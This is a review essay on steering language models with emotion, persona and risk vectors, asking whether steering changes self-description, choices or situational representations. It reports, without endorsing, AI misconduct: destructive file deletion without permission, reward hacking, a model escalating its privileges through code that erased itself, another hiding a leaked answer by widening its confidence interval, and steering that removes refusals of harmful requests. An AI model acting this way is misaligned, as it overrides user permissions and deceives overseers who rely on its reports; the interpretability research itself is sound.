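Economic games turn a choice into a number that researchers can compare with the model's explanation. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen2.5-7B play it. They built an altruism vector from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, subtracting its answers under selfish instructions from its answers under altruistic ones. Without steering, the model gave away $15 on average. With the vector added, it gave as much as $55. The word "kind" also appeared about once per response in its explanations, but hardly ever appeared without steering.

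Steering the model weakly away from altruism made it slightly stingier, as expected, but steering it strongly away increased its offers. This happened both in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both players with nothing. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness lie along different directions inside the model, so moving away from one doesn't mean moving towards the other.

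A simpler explanation may be that steering made the model's choices more random. A model that picked amounts between $0 and $100 at random would give $50 on average, so a stingy model would look more generous as it became more erratic. This could explain the offers under strong negative steering, when the model's answers were becoming less coherent. It is less convincing for the $55 gifts, which came with moderate steering and matching explanations. Comparing these results with steering in random directions at the same strength would help settle the question.

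In some games, steering changed what the model said and what it did by different amounts. Sun and Zhang used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to rate how altruistic or forgiving each response was. In a game where the model had to compensate a player it had harmed, strong altruism steering tripled the ratings but increased the payment by only 50 per cent.

A forgiveness vector even made the model's choices less forgiving in a game where it had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it before. Stronger steering increased the effect. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps, and proposed sending around $30. The judge rated this response very forgiving, but the unsteered model was more inclined to sympathize with the partner and take the risk. This result would fall in the first row of the four-outcome table because both display and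 choice changed, but it isn't deep acting, since the choices moved in the opposite direction from the display.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tested 23 small models on seven games, with scenarios taken from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and from ordinary jobs. They steered towards anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise, and used two measures:

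drift = |steered choice − neutral choice| ÷ range of possible choices

aligned drift = d × (steered choice − neutral choice) ÷ range of possible choices

Here d is +1 if research on people predicts that the emotion raises the choice, −1 if it predicts that the emotion lowers it, and 0 if it predicts neither. Suppose a model would normally offer $40 out of $100, and research predicts that anger lowers offers. If the model offers $30 when steered toward anger, drift and aligned drift are both 0.10. If it offers $50, drift is still 0.10 but aligned drift is −0.10.

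The models' choices moved a lot, but mostly not in the direction that emotions move human choices. Average drift ranged from about 0.09 to 0.39, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned in writing first, while average drift in the human direction (aligned drift) never exceeded 0.074. Random vectors produced about as much drift as emotion vectors, so a change in choices under an emotion vector is almost no evidence for the view. In the smallest Llama model, when it reasoned first, drift was 0.393 with emotion vectors and 0.401 with random vectors, but aligned drift was 0.063 with emotion vectors and 0.006 with random ones. Only this small excess in aligned drift supports the view, and it was missing in the Gemma models and sometimes reversed in a bidding game where players keep raising their bids to avoid a loss.

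Lin and colleagues asked three Qwen2.5 models to pick their current emotional state from a list while steering one layer at a time. Steering towards anger made "anger" the most likely answer at between 14 and 29 of the 88 layers, depending on the strength. Steering towards fear never made "fear" the most likely answer at low strengths, and did so at no more than 7 layers at any strength. The fear vector may not have captured fear very well, since random vectors moved choices just as far. If so, the result doesn't show that steering can change choices without changing self-reports.

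Written reasoning made most of the models more susceptible to emotion steering. In Qwen3, longer reasoning was associated with more emotional words and larger changes in choice. In these small models, steering may therefore have affected choices partly through the text the models wrote, as it did in the first zone experiment.

### Trait scores and side effects

The case for steering also draws on personality studies, which cover more behaviours but measure them less directly. As noted earlier, Bas and Novak (2025) found in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that steering slightly beat prompting on personality traits but did far worse at imitating public figures. If they are right that steering works on internal dispositions, the high personality scores are evidence that it affects something that shapes behaviour generally.

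These results are good evidence about the personality a model displays but little evidence about its choices, because the scores came from GPT-4.1, which read the steered model's answers and rated how strongly they showed each trait. Bas and Novak describe the traits as affecting "how the model speaks", and they concede that a judge may score caricature above a subtler performance. Across all 50 behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted answers. A model that ignores the question in order to sound outgoing could still score very well on extraversion.

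One of their results does bear on conduct. Steering raised the score for hallucination (making things up) by more than 60 points over prompting, and inventing facts is more than a change of tone. But a model that can no longer follow the question will also produce false statements, so this increase too may partly reflect damage to the model.

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, looked for changes outside the emotion itself. Their benchmark, PsySET, measures how well steering produces an emotion or personality trait and then tests the steered model for truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. These tests don't ask the model to be emotional, so they come closer to asking whether a disposition has changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering had the following side effects:

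- **Joy** made the model more willing to answer harmful requests and easier to trick into doing so. It also increased bias on several measures.
- **Anger** made its language more toxic, but made it better at protecting private information.
- **Both** made it less likely to correct false information in a question.

A joyful model that answers dangerous requests has changed more than its tone. Prompting the model to be joyful also weakened its safety, so the effect isn't specific to adding vectors. The other results are more ambiguous. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suspect that the angry model leaked less because it gave shorter answers and refused more often, which could follow from a curt style. Joy and anger both made the model worse at correcting falsehoods, so the cause may be the disturbance from steering rather than either emotion.

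PsySET also shows that a steered model can display an emotion in one kind of output but not in another. With one set of vectors added at every layer, the model expressed the intended emotion in 73 per cent of its open-ended texts but picked that emotion in under 2 per cent of multiple-choice self-reports. With vectors made from different text and added at two middle layers, the figures were about 75 and 99 per cent. A researcher who relied on the self-reports would have concluded that the first set had failed.

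Other vectors have clearer effects on how a model approaches a task. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on the right course. Steering one way along it made the model persist with its current approach to a maths problem, and steering the other way made it backtrack. The model's answer about whether it would reach the right solution changed in line with its behaviour.

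A disposition should also carry over from one kind of situation to another. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors against cheating from coding transcripts and found that they reduced cheating in tasks outside coding. Some of their methods changed an activation only when it moved too far toward cheating, so most of the model's reasoning was unchanged. The carry-over to other tasks is evidence that steering can reach a general tendency, but not that an emotion vector does, because they made these vectors from examples of models cheating, refusing to cheat or citing rules against it.

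## The view that steering changes self-description and not conduct

A second view is that steering changes how a model describes itself but leaves most of its choices as they were. Steering would then be close to surface acting. A model steered towards boldness, for example, would describe itself as a gambler but bet as it did before. A research group based at Caltech has made most of the case for this view, first with prompts and then with steering vectors. Its experiments pair a questionnaire about a trait with a task that should reveal the same trait, and measure how much an intervention changes the results of each.

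### Personas in questionnaires and in tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 models trained to follow instructions, from a small Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in two questionnaires written for people. One, the Big Five Inventory, scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other scores self-control. The models then did tasks borrowed from psychology. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had a model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and checked whether it changed its answer. To measure risk-taking, they used the Columbia Card Task, in which a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a large penalty.

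Questionnaire answers poorly predicted behaviour on the tasks. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested whether they could detect the persona from a model's answers. The odds that a model had received the persona were about 50 times as high when it scored one standard deviation higher on agreeableness in the questionnaires (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but only 1.03 times as high when it scored one standard deviation higher on sycophancy (a coefficient of 0.03). Across the three styles, the coefficients ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, so the persona had at most a small effect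 on conduct. A persona with strong self-control also showed up in the questionnaire but not reliably in the card task.

The change in questionnaire answers is not very surprising, because a model that has just read an instruction to be agreeable can repeat it when asked whether it is agreeable. The lack of a matching change in conduct is weaker evidence than it looks, because broad traits don't predict particular actions well in people either. Correlations between the two rarely exceed .20, so a behavioral test might barely detect a persona that affected a model's conduct as much as personality affects a person's.

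In a follow-up addressing this objection, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in the task itself, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intention and conduct correlated at .40 on average across three tasks, about as strongly as in people, but the Big Five scores still did not predict conduct.

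The agreement between self-reports and behaviour partly disappeared when the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations. For honesty, measured by how reliably a model judged its own confidence, the correlation fell only from .67 to .53. For sycophancy it fell from .47 to −.07. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups (.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−.02). The most likely explanation is that answering questions about deferring to others had prompted the models to behave in line with their answers. Overall, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B gave self-reports that predicted their conduct across conversations. Personas made self-reports more consistent in most cases, but did not restore the link to conduct for any of the other nine models.

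Some mismatches between self-report and behaviour may just reflect good judgement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which compared what 25 models reported about themselves with what they did in scenarios written to match the questionnaire statements, also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. But a model might endorse putting other people's perspectives first and still advise against it when the other person's opinion is harmful, as most people would.

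All of this evidence comes from comparing one output with another. A questionnaire and a card game are such different texts that they may put a model into different internal states, and the mismatch would then be little evidence about whether a single disposition produces both outputs. Steering lets researchers address this problem by adding exactly the same vector during both tasks.

### Nine ways to build a risk-taking vector

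In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. They built risk-taking vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by the source of the contrast.

| Family | Methods | What the vector contrasts |
|---|---|---|
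| Task instructions | 2 | Orders or intentions to take risks in the task, against orders or intentions to be careful |
| Own choices | 2 | Rounds in which the model itself would go far, against rounds in which it would stop early |
| Risk descriptions | 3 | A person who seeks thrills, gambles or speculates, against a cautious person |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | A person with the personality typical of risk-takers, against the opposite, with no mention of risk |

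The two tasks were the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the player loses the money if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown point. In both tasks, the model had to commit to a number in advance. The first questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory, scored for resemblance to a typical risk-taker. On the second, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race.

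The researchers did not have the models write out their answers. They read the probability that each model gave to every possible answer and turned it into a score. For the cards:

score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

A score of zero means the model is as likely as not to turn over more than half the deck. A vector's effect, which the paper calls its swing, is the score when the researchers add the vector minus the score when they subtract it.

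Raw swings are hard to compare across models, because some models are much easier to steer than others. On the card task, swings varied ten times as widely in Qwen as in Ministral. So Kocielnik and colleagues also steered each model with eight random directions and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the swings those directions produced, which they call a control SD. If a model's control SD is 0.05, a vector with a swing of 0.4 has an effect of 8 control SDs.

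An effect counted only if it differed from the average for the eight random directions by more than 3.5 of their standard deviations, in the intended direction. This cut-off corresponds to a 99 per cent band. It would be about 2.6 with a very large number of random directions, but eight give only a rough estimate of the spread, so it has to be higher. Testing against zero would have been much more lenient, because the researchers repeated each measurement under 20 variations of persona, layers and wording, and with that much averaging even a shift of a fraction of a card can be statistically significant.

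### Two kinds of vector, two kinds of effect

The table gives the median effect of each family in control SDs. A "case" is one method in one model on one task.

| Family | Effect on behaviour | Behaviour cases above 3.5 | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 |
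| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 |

The vectors made from descriptions of a person cleared the threshold in 31 of the 40 self-report cases but in none of the 40 behavioural cases. One vector came from a description of someone who happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards. Steering with it made models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not reliably make them turn over more cards.

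By contrast, the vectors made from the models' own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, and their effect on self-report was within the range that random directions produced.

To test whether the description vectors were too weak, the researchers tried strengths up to eight times the original. The average effect on behaviour stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control SDs. A few individual cases cleared the threshold, but some of them moved in the wrong direction, with Qwen becoming more cautious at cards. The researchers also gave the models the same descriptions as ordinary prompts, which typically moved the scores about 11 times as far as steering at the original strength. Even then, only about 15 per cent of the combined movement was in the tasks, and the rest was in the questionnaires. For task instructions given as prompts, the split was about even. The lack of effect on behaviour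 therefore seems to come from the descriptions and not from steering as a technique.

### Taking the cues out of a vector

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since they changed both behaviour and self-report. But one of them told the model to flip as many cards as possible, which concerns quantity as well as risk, so a vector built from it might just make large numbers more likely.

To check, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more vectors for surface features of the tasks and questionnaires. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Neither sentence mentioned risk, but this vector shifted results on the card task more than the vector made from orders to take maximum risks (2.9 against 1.9 on the same scale).

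They then removed these features from the risk vectors by projection. If q is a cue direction of length 1 and v is the steering vector, the cleaned vector is:

v′ = v − (v · q)q

Suppose v is (3, 4, 0) and the cue lies along the first number, so that q is (1, 0, 0). Then v · q is 3, and the cleaned vector is (0, 4, 0). Steering with it no longer changes the first number and changes the second as much as before. For 12 cues, the researchers first converted the cues into directions at right angles to one another, then subtracted the part of v along each direction.

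Without the cues, the task-instruction vectors kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, with a 95 per cent interval from 18 to 47. Another way of averaging gives 14 per cent. The remaining effect on behaviour was below the threshold at every strength. The same vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-report, so without the cues their effects were much like those of the personality descriptions.

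This test may be too harsh. In both tasks, taking a risk means naming a large number, so removing the "many cards" direction could remove part of the risk-taking along with the cue, as the researchers recognize. Still, the own-choice vectors also work by making models name larger numbers, and they kept 74 per cent of their effect, so the projection doesn't prevent a vector from changing the answer.

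The vectors that moved behaviour were also nearly at right angles to those that moved self-report, so a push along one produces almost no movement along the other. When the researchers removed any component along the self-report vectors from the behaviour vectors, the task-instruction and own-choice vectors kept 97 and 92 per cent of their effects on behaviour. Removing the behaviour component from the self-report vectors left the task-instruction vectors' effect on self-report intact.

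But two vectors can be at right angles where researchers add them and still depend on the same later computations. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the own-choice directions from the model's activations at every layer, and not just from the steering vector, task instructions kept only 29 per cent of their effect on self-report. They don't interpret this result, but it is a reason to doubt that self-report and conduct are separate. In a further experiment, they combined the two kinds of vector and could make a model's reported risk-taking conflict with its actual risk-taking.

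### The choice vectors and the other task

The results don't support the conclusion that the own-choice vectors found the model's real appetite for risk, even if the description vectors found only its self-image. A disposition to take risks should show in both the balloon task and the card task, but on the task they were not built from, the own-choice vectors kept just 7 per cent of their effect. One built from the balloon task changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03.

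The way the researchers built these vectors may explain this. They showed the model rounds of the card game with varying stakes and numbers of penalty cards, then sorted the rounds by how many cards the model would turn over. The model presumably turned over more cards when the odds were good, so the vector could represent how favourable the round is rather than how bold the player is. Similarly, a clerk who waives more fees because she believes the airline has relaxed its policy has not become kinder, and we wouldn't expect her to describe herself differently or be more generous in another job.

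So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the name of this view suggests. Steering with a description of a risk-taker changed self-description but not these two choices, and nothing in the experiment changed a general disposition to take risks. These models may have no such disposition. People are not a clear standard for comparison either. In a large study cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, people's scores on different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their behaviour in risk tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with their behaviour in other risk tasks. A vector that did change a general disposition to take risks might therefore have little effect on how many cards a model turned over.

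The study also covers only one trait, in mid-size models that made single decisions without written reasoning. Two of its four measures have weaknesses. In the balloon task, the models rarely began their answer with a bare number, so the score is based on about 4 per cent of the probability. On DOSPERT, dividing by the random spread made the models less comparable instead of more, so the figure of 33.4 for task instructions deserves less weight than the others.

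### Why some vectors do change conduct

These results must be reconciled with the experiments in which steering did change what models did, including Anthropic's on blackmail and cheating. The closest comparison is with Sun and Zhang, whose altruism vector more than tripled gifts in the Dictator Game. Their model is also one of the four in the risk study. One of that study's three risk-description methods built its vector in much the same way, from the model's own answers in a role, but failed to change gambling.

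Part of the difference may be how closely the vector's source material resembled the test. Sun and Zhang built their vector from dilemmas about topics such as charitable giving and tested it on giving money away. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, since the risk descriptions mentioned gambling on cards. Sun and Zhang's experiment lacked a random-direction control, so it is unclear how large their effect would be in control SDs.

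Sun and Zhang also asked for a short justification with each decision, whereas the model in the risk study had no chance to write one. When Sun and Zhang steered their model away from altruism, the word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per response in the Dictator Game, and when they steered it towards altruism, the word almost disappeared. The model was giving a different kind of reason, and its choices may have followed from those reasons.

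Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, give some support to this explanation, and they studied risk directly. They steered Qwen3-4B towards fear and offered it choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10 per cent chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average. When the unsteered model could reason in writing first, it almost always chose the option with the higher average value. The researchers described how much the model valued a sum of money x with the formula:

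u(x) = x^ρ

For the unsteered model, ρ was about 1, so $100 counted for 20 times as much as $5. Steering with a fear vector lowered ρ. If ρ fell to 0.5, for example, the sure $5 would be worth about 2.2 and the gamble 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the model would take the $5. The steered model was more cautious but still responded to how good the gamble was, whereas a prompt telling the model to be afraid made it turn down almost every gamble.

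So an emotion vector did change risky choices, in a model even smaller than those in the risk study. But Tak and colleagues found that for many tasks steering was "largely cosmetic without thinking mode", meaning when the model did not write out its reasoning before answering. Without written reasoning, models also often failed basic tests of consistent preference, such as choosing A over C after choosing A over B and B over C. Such a model may have no stable attitude to risk for a vector to change, which would explain why trait descriptions did not change the single-step answers in the risk study.

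The reasoning differed between the two methods. A model prompted to be afraid reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do, while a model steered with the fear vector reasoned in a frightened tone. By analogy with people, the prompted model was playing a part, and the steered one seems closer to deep acting. However, the steered model might have avoided the gamble because it had just written several anxious sentences, in which case the displayed emotion would have caused the choice.

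Written reasoning can't account for every case. When Berg and Kaiser kept the text identical and steered a model only while it reread a passage, its later choice still changed. Their vector represented valence, or how pleasant something is, which bears on almost any choice between two options. A model has to translate a description of a thrill-seeker into a number of cards before the description can affect its choice. This might be why valence affects choices that personality descriptions don't, although nobody has tested both kinds of vector on the same tasks.

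A vector can also change conduct without much changing the trait it is named after. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five trait vectors in an agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78 per cent of its actions were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, that fell to 5 per cent, and the agent mostly searched and ran code on its own. These figures count the agent's actions, not its answers to a questionnaire, so they show a change in conduct. But all five vectors mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. The one meant to alter how it handled risk moved the measure of risk by 0.40 standard deviations and the measure of autonomy by 1.29, so measuring only risk would have missed most of its effect.

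### Refusals and the words they begin with

Some of the changes in conduct under emotion steering might themselves be superficial. Sun and colleagues attribute the changes they found in refusal and sycophancy to shifted word probabilities, and their valence–arousal study is the most detailed test of that idea. Raising emotional intensity as far as possible made Llama 3.1 8B more sycophantic and reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 87 to 5 per cent. Steering along random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than 2 or 3 points.

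The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77 per cent of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers, which often began with "Here" or "Yes". Refusal words lie towards the unpleasant end of the model's emotional space, so steering changes how likely they are. With a moderate increase in intensity, the share of harmful requests for which a refusal word was the most likely first word fell from 91 to 68 per cent, and the refusal rate fell from 86.5 to 59.5 per cent.

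These two falls would occur together on either account, though. If steering had changed how the model assessed the request, "I can't" would also have become less likely, because the model uses those words to refuse. To separate cause from effect, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 words of refusal and compliance at what they describe as their unsteered values, and let the model write. Refusals fell to 26 per cent even with no steering. Freezing the scores of 21 random words made no difference. They conclude that refusal consists partly of these words.

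The test shows that the words matter, but not that steering works only through them. Freezing scores at their unsteered values should have changed nothing in an unsteered model, but it did, so the procedure must have disturbed the model in some other way. More tellingly, steering towards lower intensity still raised refusals from 26 to 44 per cent with the 21 words frozen. If steering acted only through those words, the rate should have stayed at 26 per cent. Other words may have produced the rest of the effect, or steering may have changed something earlier in the computation.

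Another of their findings fits the surface account better. The emotional axes were almost at right angles to the direction that researchers normally use to control refusal, so the steering apparently changed the refusal rate without much changing the model's main representation of refusing. The same caution applies as in the risk study, because later layers can combine directions that start out at right angles.

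Sun and colleagues present word probabilities as one plausible way that steering could change behaviour, and allow that it may also affect planning they did not measure. Their account is a reasonable partial explanation for refusal. It is much less secure for sycophancy, which fell from 78 to 61 per cent on a set of political questions when they lowered the intensity. They ran the word-freezing test on refusals, and a model has no stock phrase like "I can't" for giving in to a user's opinion.

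## The view that emotion vectors track the situation

The first two views disagree about how much steering changes, but both assume that an emotion vector represents an emotion. Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, questioned that assumption in April 2026. She suggests that a model represents its situation: how tight the constraints are, how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. Writers tend to call a character desperate who has run out of options, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will partly represent that situation too. On this view, steering with an emotion vector acts on a rough proxy for whatever drives the model's behaviour.

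Suppose the clerk at the rebooking desk is tense because her supervisor is counting the fees she waives. A sedative would soften her voice, but she would keep charging the fee because her supervisor would still be counting. Peiris expects something similar from a model steered towards calm. Its tone may change, but its representation of the situation, and so its choice, would stay the same.

### How a stand-in could still work

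Suppose a model's choice depends on how far its activation lies along a situation direction s = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the emotion vector is e = (1, 0, 0). Both have length 1, and e · s = 0.6. Pushing along e moves the choice 60 per cent as far as an equal push along s, so a researcher who tried only e might conclude that the emotion was the cause. Now suppose that a misbehaviour depends on the direction (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with e is zero. In this simple case, an emotion probe would not detect the activation behind the misbehaviour, and steering along e would not change it.

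Anthropic's 171 vectors cover far more than one direction, but the researchers chose each one by naming an emotion. Emotion probes can't detect anything at right angles to all 171. Peiris worries that some of the most dangerous behaviour comes from directions the probes can't detect. If so, a developer who monitored a model for desperation would miss it.

Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, an explainer from a Stanford neuroscience group, describes emotions as a compact vocabulary for situations as well as for feelings and behaviour. A story about a desperate character contains both the despair and the hopeless situation, and an emotion vector averaged over many such stories doesn't separate the two.

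### Relaxed models and destructive commands

Peiris took most of her evidence from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing. Besides emotion vectors, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder and an activation verbaliser. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary language, and its descriptions sometimes include made-up details.

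Anthropic collected coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the act and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue it. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Steering with persona vectors, which represent personality traits, for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" did too. In unsteered transcripts, readings for pleasant emotions were also higher before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think.

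Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet both had the same effect. She infers that both move the model into a careful, risk-aware context. That may be right, but paranoid people and perfectionists both double-check things, so the emotion account can explain the result just as easily. Anthropic's own explanation is that pleasant emotions push the model to act now and unpleasant ones push it to stop and think.

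Her explanation of the destructive acts themselves is less convincing. She suggests that the model represents itself as competent and decisive, with a clear path ahead, and that its training text presents such action favorably. But "peaceful" and "relaxed" are odd words for that state, and sound more like a description of a worker who skips a check because nothing seems wrong.

Peiris's case is stronger if we compare these results with the earlier ones from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering towards "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating. Here, steering towards "relaxed", which means nearly the same thing, made the model's behaviour worse. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an emotion vector's effect depends heavily on what the model is doing. Calm may likewise help a person resist cheating in an exam but lead them to skip a safety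 check.

She also cites the card's tests of which tasks models prefer. Preference had a correlation of .35 to .43 with the intensity of the emotion readings, depending on the model, but only −.14 to .22 with their pleasantness. If the vectors measured something like enjoyment, pleasantness should have correlated more strongly with preference.

### Desperation that rises and falls

The card also describes a transcript in which a user asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed, then fell when it settled for a trivial special case. The vector spiked again when the model expressed doubt that even this would work. Finally, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

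In another transcript, a broken tool returned no output 847 times in a row. "Frustrated" peaked early, and "desperate" built up slowly while the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. "Sorry" rose towards the end, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

Anthropic also saw desperation build up before some cases of reward hacking and drop once the model had cheated. Peiris attributes this to a change in the model's situation, from having no way forward to having an illegitimate one. She thinks satisfaction with a wrong proof is a problem for the emotion account, because the model had achieved nothing. But people's emotions depend on what they believe. A student who hands in a wrong proof, thinking it's right, may well feel satisfied, and a student who finds a way to cheat may feel relieved.

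These transcripts can't show whether desperation caused anything, since Anthropic measured the vectors in them without steering. The readings may also partly reflect the model's own words, such as "This is getting desperate", which it wrote in a code comment during the broken-tool episode.

### Cover-ups without emotion readings

Peiris's third class of evidence is two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The verbaliser's descriptions sounded excited while the model planned this ("OH WAIT - even better!") and strategic during the clean-up ("cleanup to avoid detection"). Features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were also active.

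In the other episode, the model accidentally found the answer to its task through an overly broad database search. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so the result wouldn't look suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

As Peiris says, the card reports no emotion readings for either episode, so we can't tell whether the emotion vectors were active. Her argument also oversimplifies by treating autoencoder features as the tool for situations and emotion vectors as the tool for emotions. Elsewhere in the card, an autoencoder feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them.

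When Anthropic strongly amplified another feature, for unsafe and risky code, while the model was searching for login credentials, the model often refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature encodes both the risky act and a negative attitude towards it. The ten emotion vectors closest to it were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. If a single feature encodes both the situation and an emotional reaction to it, it may not be possible to say clearly which one drives behaviour.

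### What happens to the hidden feeling

Surface acting requires a feeling that belongs to the actor and persists while she displays another, as the clerk stays angry while she smiles. Emotion vectors don't behave like this. Anthropic describes them as mainly "local", meaning they encode the emotion most relevant to what the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story, for example, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and they may return to representing Claude's when the story ends.

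A model can also represent two people's emotions at once. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which compares models with Aristotle's account of character, notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. In a conversation between a furious passenger and a patient clerk, it could represent both the fury and the patience, and neither would have to be the model's own mood.

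The Mythos Preview card gives an example of how quickly these readings can change. Anthropic asked the model about conversations ending, once in neutral terms and once with a positive slant. The positive version produced more pleasant readings while the model read the question, but the difference had disappeared by the time it began to answer. The readings became slightly more pleasant again later in the response.

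On this view, if the "desperate" vector is active while Claude cheats in calm prose, that shows only that desperation is relevant to that passage. Claude may not have been hiding desperation all along, and it may not still be desperate in the next task.

Anthropic looked for emotions that Mythos Preview represented but didn't express. It asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances and compared the probe readings with another model's ratings of the emotion in the answers. The correlations ranged from .18 for calm to .46 for how pleasant the emotion was. For some answers, the probe readings indicated more negative emotion than the ratings did, as one would expect if Mythos Preview were hiding emotion. But most of these answers described an emotion without expressing it. In one, Mythos Preview mentioned something like resistance and added that it was "Not distress exactly". The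 other model rated this as curiosity, while the probe reading for depression was two standard deviations above average. The probe may have responded only to the subject of the sentence.

A local representation can still have lasting effects. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment with two meaningless zones, steering changed a choice the model made after the steering had stopped, even when the text was identical. Berg and Kaiser also asked the model which zone Sam, a person who had visited neither, would choose. Steering changed these predictions at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. Most of the models could still repeat the passages word for word, so steering hadn't damaged their memory of the text.

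Berg and Kaiser conclude that the pleasantness had mainly become a property of the zone, available to anyone choosing. This is closer to Peiris's view than to the idea of a hidden mood. It doesn't fully match her view, because the model retained an evaluation, and evaluating things as good or bad is a large part of what emotions do.

### Comparison with biological emotion

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compare Anthropic's findings with what emotions do in people and other animals. This is the same James Gross whose model of emotion regulation underlies much of the research on surface and deep acting. He and Amit Goldenberg don't think that a lack of bodily arousal, or even of conscious feeling, rules out emotion in a model. They look for two functions instead:

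- **Interpretation:** an emotion helps to evaluate what a situation means for the individual, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another.
- **Reorganisation:** an emotion changes how the whole system works for a while. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act.

They find partial support for the first, because Claude's representations respond to the emotional significance of a conversation. They hesitate because Anthropic found a consistent vector for each emotion, whereas brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion. They conclude that Anthropic probably found representations of emotional concepts rather than the states those concepts refer to.

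This objection is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic made each vector by averaging over many stories, which would produce a single direction even if the activations varied widely between stories. The objection is also hard to reconcile with their statement that emotions need not take any specific physical form.

Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence for reorganisation mixed, but they mostly argue against it. They say Claude's emotion representations change its output without narrowing attention, speeding up decisions or shifting motivation, but they discuss only the Sonnet 4.5 study. In the Mythos Preview experiments, steering towards relaxation made the model deliberate less before it acted, which is at least a change in how it reached a decision. A fixed architecture doesn't rule out reorganisation either, because a transformer recalculates what to attend to from its current activations,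 and steering changes those. Researchers would have to measure whether an emotion vector narrows attention.

Their account also weakens the contrast Peiris draws. If interpreting a situation is one of the two main things an emotion does, a representation of "no options left and time running out" could be part of something emotion-like rather than an alternative to it.

### Could any result count against it?

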